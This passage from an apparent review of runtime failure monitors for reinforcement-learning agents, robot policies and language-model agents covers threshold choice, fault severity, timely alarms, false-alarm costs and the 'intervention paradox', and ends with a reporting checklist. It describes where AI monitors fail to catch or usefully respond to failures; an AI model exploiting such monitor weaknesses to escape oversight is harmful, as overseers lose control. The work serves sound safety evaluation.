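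PEDM has the opposite problem. It ranked abnormal steps above normal ones better than any other detector, but its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data, and few abnormal scores exceeded that. On the main-engine fault, it raised no alarm in time to count in any of the 20 runs. In the later comparison, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and the average delay was 12.5 steps. The faults and environments also differed, so the threshold explains only part of the improvement. With this threshold, PEDM also raised an alarm at about 5% of normal steps, or 25 in a normal run of 500.

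### How severe a fault to inject

Even a poor detector performs well if the fault is large enough. Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM at several severities of the fault that enlarges all changes in state.

| Size of each change in state, compared with normal | AUROC | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 0.608 | 70% |
| 1.3 times | 0.714 | 56% |
| 1.6 times | 0.826 | 40% |
| 1.9 times | 0.882 | 29% |
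| 2.2 times | 0.927 | 17% |

The 0.927 in the main results comes from the most severe setting, in which the lander moves more than twice as far per step as it should. For a 15% change, the value drops to 0.608.

Researchers who choose the fault severity after seeing the scores can make almost any detector come out best. For the later comparison, Mittag and colleagues therefore chose the severities before running any detector. They measured how much each setting altered a run and defined five levels, from about 20% to 100% of the largest effect they could achieve. They rejected a combination of fault and environment if, for example, a higher setting had a smaller effect or the simulation became unstable. Of 54 combinations, 39 qualified.

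This method protects against favouritism, but the tests can still be easy. The two hardest faults on Lunar Lander, delayed readings and the fault tied to one action, each failed to qualify in four of the six environments. The main comparison included only the four faults that qualified in every environment, so neither of these two affected the final ranking. This is one reason to expect higher averages in the main comparison than in the first benchmark.

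### The 2021 benchmark

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) reached a different conclusion about ensembles in an earlier study, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In two simple tasks, a cart with a pole and a swinging pendulum, they set gravity, masses, lengths and forces to between a twentieth and twenty times their normal values. In the video game Pong, they added noise or blur to the images or made them coarser. They then tested detectors on the versions in which the agent failed.

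All three detectors measured how much repeated estimates of the agent's outputs differed. One was an ensemble. The other two used a single network and randomly switched off some of its units (MC Dropout) or connections (MC DropConnect) for each estimate. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that ensembles worked best overall, although MC Dropout did better on the pendulum.

Their main results are the best of several trials, which makes inconsistent methods look better than they are. With the cart under eight times normal gravity, MC DropConnect's best AUROC was 0.992, but its five trials averaged 0.824 and the lowest was 0.693. With a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble's best trial scored 0.993, but its average was 0.883, almost the same as MC DropConnect's 0.880.

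In Pong, the ensemble did clearly better on blurred images, with 0.910 against 0.707 at one setting. MC DropConnect had the higher best score in four of the six settings with added noise, despite the text's claim that the ensemble led on every kind of corruption. None of the three methods compares a prediction with what happens next. When Mittag and colleagues later included detectors that do, ensemble disagreement did worse than PEDM in both of their studies. The 2021 result is therefore best read as a comparison among three measures of disagreement.

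### Alarms that come in time to prevent a drop

Detecting a disturbance is useful to an operator only if there is still time to respond. Haider and colleagues tested whether detection on their robot arm came early enough for stopping the motors to prevent drops from more than 10 centimetres.

They first had to find out how late the fallback could take over. For each episode with such a drop, they recreated the starting conditions and ran the policy again, but stopped the motors one step before the drop. If the box still fell, they tried again with the stop one step earlier, and repeated this until the box no longer fell. An alarm counted as correct only if it came before the last step at which stopping would have prevented the drop.

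The next table gives the results for PEDM, with 100 episodes per disturbance. The fourth column is the average warning the fallback needed.

| Disturbance | Episodes with a drop | Preventable by stopping | Steps of warning needed | AUROC for the disturbance | Drops with an alarm in time | Other episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice the size | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
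| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Ball instead of box | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Box moving sideways | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

AUROC is a poor guide here to how often alarms come in time. It was 0.98 for both the ball and the moving box, but PEDM gave timely warning of 81% of drops with the ball and 29% with the moving box. Much of the difference is due to the fallback, since stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops with the moving box. The published rates correspond to whole numbers of episodes only if unpreventable drops count as misses. If they do, PEDM raised a timely alarm in about 20 of the 27 episodes where stopping would have helped.

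The choice of detector also mattered. With the box near the table's edge, a nearest-neighbour detector warned in time of 92% of the drops, compared with 75% for PEDM. With the heavy box, the nearest-neighbour detector warned in time of only 10% of the drops, since the state doesn't include weight.

The last column shows how often the monitor raised an alarm in episodes without a drop. With the box near the edge, PEDM did so in about 46 of 88 such episodes. Only 11 of all 100 episodes failed, so at least 35 of those 46 would have completed the task if nobody had stopped the arm. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is overly sensitive and prone to false positives as a safety measure. The total number of unnecessary stops could be higher, because the table covers only disturbed episodes and leaves out how often the monitor would stop the arm in normal operation.

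The experiment also assumes that if stopping works at one step, it works at every earlier step. This is plausible for an arm that freezes, but it doesn't hold for every fallback.

### When a response does more harm than good

A fallback that tries to rescue the task instead of stopping can save a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in agents controlled by large language models. A second model, the critic, predicted whether the agent would fail. If failure seemed likely, the program undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions.

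Let *p* be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, *g* the share of those failures that become successes with the critic, and *d* the share of successes that become failures. The success rate then changes by

$$\Delta = p\,g-(1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*g* + *d*). In a pilot with simulated household tasks, *g* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the critic could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time without it. It failed 89% of the time, and the success rate rose by 4.7 percentage points with the better of the two responses.

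The same critic reduced performance on easier tasks. Although its overall AUROC was 0.94, one agent's success rate in answering questions fell from 64% to at best 38%. A critic with 23 times as many parameters predicted failures no better.

The formula applies to any agent, but *g* and *d* are harder to measure when the agent acts partly at random. Such an agent may fail a task once and complete it the next time without help. If the researchers compare one run with the critic and one without, some of the apparent rescues and disruptions are due to chance.

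### RESCUE: restarting from the same moment

A simulator can reduce that problem by returning to the same moment many times. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did this with two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They saved the complete state of the robot and its policy every eight or ten steps. From each saved state they examined, they restarted the run at least four times for each of two responses, with small random changes to the arm's movements. One response was to let the policy continue, and the other was a fixed script that pauses, puts down whatever the gripper is holding, backs away and then lets the policy try again. The study took 128,340 restarts.

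The researchers called a state recoverable if the estimated chance of finishing the task in the remaining time was at least 50%. Of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures in the main test, 14 contained a recoverable state if the policy continued, compared with 33 if the script intervened. But when they weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements, the script made matters worse, reducing the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87 at the higher noise level.

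Recoverability didn't always decline with time either. In eight of 20 failures examined more closely, the script failed from earlier states but worked from some later ones. A monitor's designers therefore can't assume that an earlier alarm is always better.

### What a false alarm costs

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then estimated the value of the simplest response, which is to stop the robot, reset the task and start again. In their model a failed attempt has to end in a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the time the robot would have wasted. A false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt that nobody needed. The break-even false alarm rate, measured over successful attempts, is

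$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{r\,c\,(T_f-t_f)}{1+c\,(t_s-T_s)+C}$$

All costs are in units of one reset. The table gives the values for OpenVLA-OFT with a monitor that counts the time since the gripper last moved by more than a centimetre.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of attempts that fail | 13.72% |
| *r* | Share of failures that raise an alarm | 87.9% |
| *T_f* | Length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
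| *t_f* | Average step of a correct alarm | 133 |
| *T_s* | Natural length of the successful attempts that the monitor interrupts | 116 steps |
| *t_s* | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 |
| *c* | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
| *C* | Expected cost of completing a task without a monitor | 0.2972 |

A correct alarm saves 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wastes about 1.24 resets, so it cancels the savings from about 14 correct alarms. The formula gives a break-even false alarm rate of 1.0%. The researchers had set the threshold for a rate of 5%, and the actual rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Using the monitor therefore used an estimated 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening.

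Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford false alarms in only about 3% of successful attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, and slightly over 2% with π0.5. Two other monitors fell short in different ways:

- A monitor that used OpenVLA-OFT's internal features ranked failures well, but its threshold didn't carry over to new data. With a target of 5%, its false alarm rate averaged 26.5%, and it added about 0.50 resets per completed task.
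- A monitor for π0.5 measured how much eight proposed actions differed. Its false alarm rate was only 2.3%, about what a perfect detector could afford, yet the estimated cost was still positive, at 0.02 resets. It didn't recognise every failure, and certainly not at the first step.

Responding with the script instead of a reset cut the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor was demonstrably better than doing nothing in the main tests. When the researchers chose each threshold to minimise cost, the best threshold in five of eight cases was so high that the monitor never raised an alarm.

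Alarms did help with the weakened policies, which failed more often. The monitor based on internal features gave a net benefit in three of six evaluations. The largest benefit, about 0.04 resets per task, came where the policy failed in 34% of attempts.

These results depend heavily on the penalty assigned to a failure. The researchers chose the penalties themselves, and every failure in their simulations was an attempt that ran out of time. If each failure also caused damage equal to the penalty for one reset, and the correct alarms all came early enough to prevent it, the same reasoning would raise the gripper monitor's break-even rate from 1% to about 11%. Its actual rate of 7.25% would then be acceptable. The finding that alarms lose more than they save therefore applies to robots that fail harmlessly, and shouldn't be extended to a car approaching a pedestrian.

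### Episode length as a clue

The timeouts also distorted the measures of detection. All 262 failures in the study lasted the maximum of 220 steps, while successful attempts ended when the robot finished. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a detector that used only the time elapsed in each attempt. Its AUROC was 1.000 in every test because every failure was longer than every success, but it could identify a failure with certainty only when the time was up.

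The length of an attempt can also help a real monitor. Researchers often summarise an attempt by its highest score, and a longer attempt has more chances to produce a high one. The effect is even stronger for a monitor that counts steps without progress, since its score can keep rising until the timeout. When the researchers used only the scores from an early part of each attempt, the gripper monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

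Late alarms need a similar control. Most of the monitors' alarms came after the last recoverable state, but with OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, because the chance to recover often ended early. A fixed timer was also a strong baseline. Stopping every OpenVLA-OFT attempt at step 168 added only 0.004 resets per task compared with never intervening, far fewer than the gripper monitor added.

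### What a credible evaluation reports

- The condition that counts as abnormal, and the step at which it begins in each run.
- Whether the researchers edited stored runs or disturbed live ones, and whether the agent itself received any faulty readings.
- The size of each fault in physical terms, how the researchers chose it, and which faults they left out.
- Results for each fault separately, averaged over several independently trained agents, with the spread between them.
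- Scores from undisturbed runs at the same steps, and the result for a detector that knows only the time elapsed.
- The rule for setting the threshold, and the false alarm rate it produced on new normal runs, both per step and per episode.
- The detection delay in runs with an alarm, the number of runs without one, and the delay of random alarms at the same rate.
- The fallback, the states from which it still works, and the share of alarms that came in time.
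- Outcomes with and without the monitor from the same starting points, including the successful runs that it spoiled.
- The expected failure rate in real operation, and the assumed costs of a failure, a false alarm and a reset.
- A comparison with never intervening and with a simple timer.
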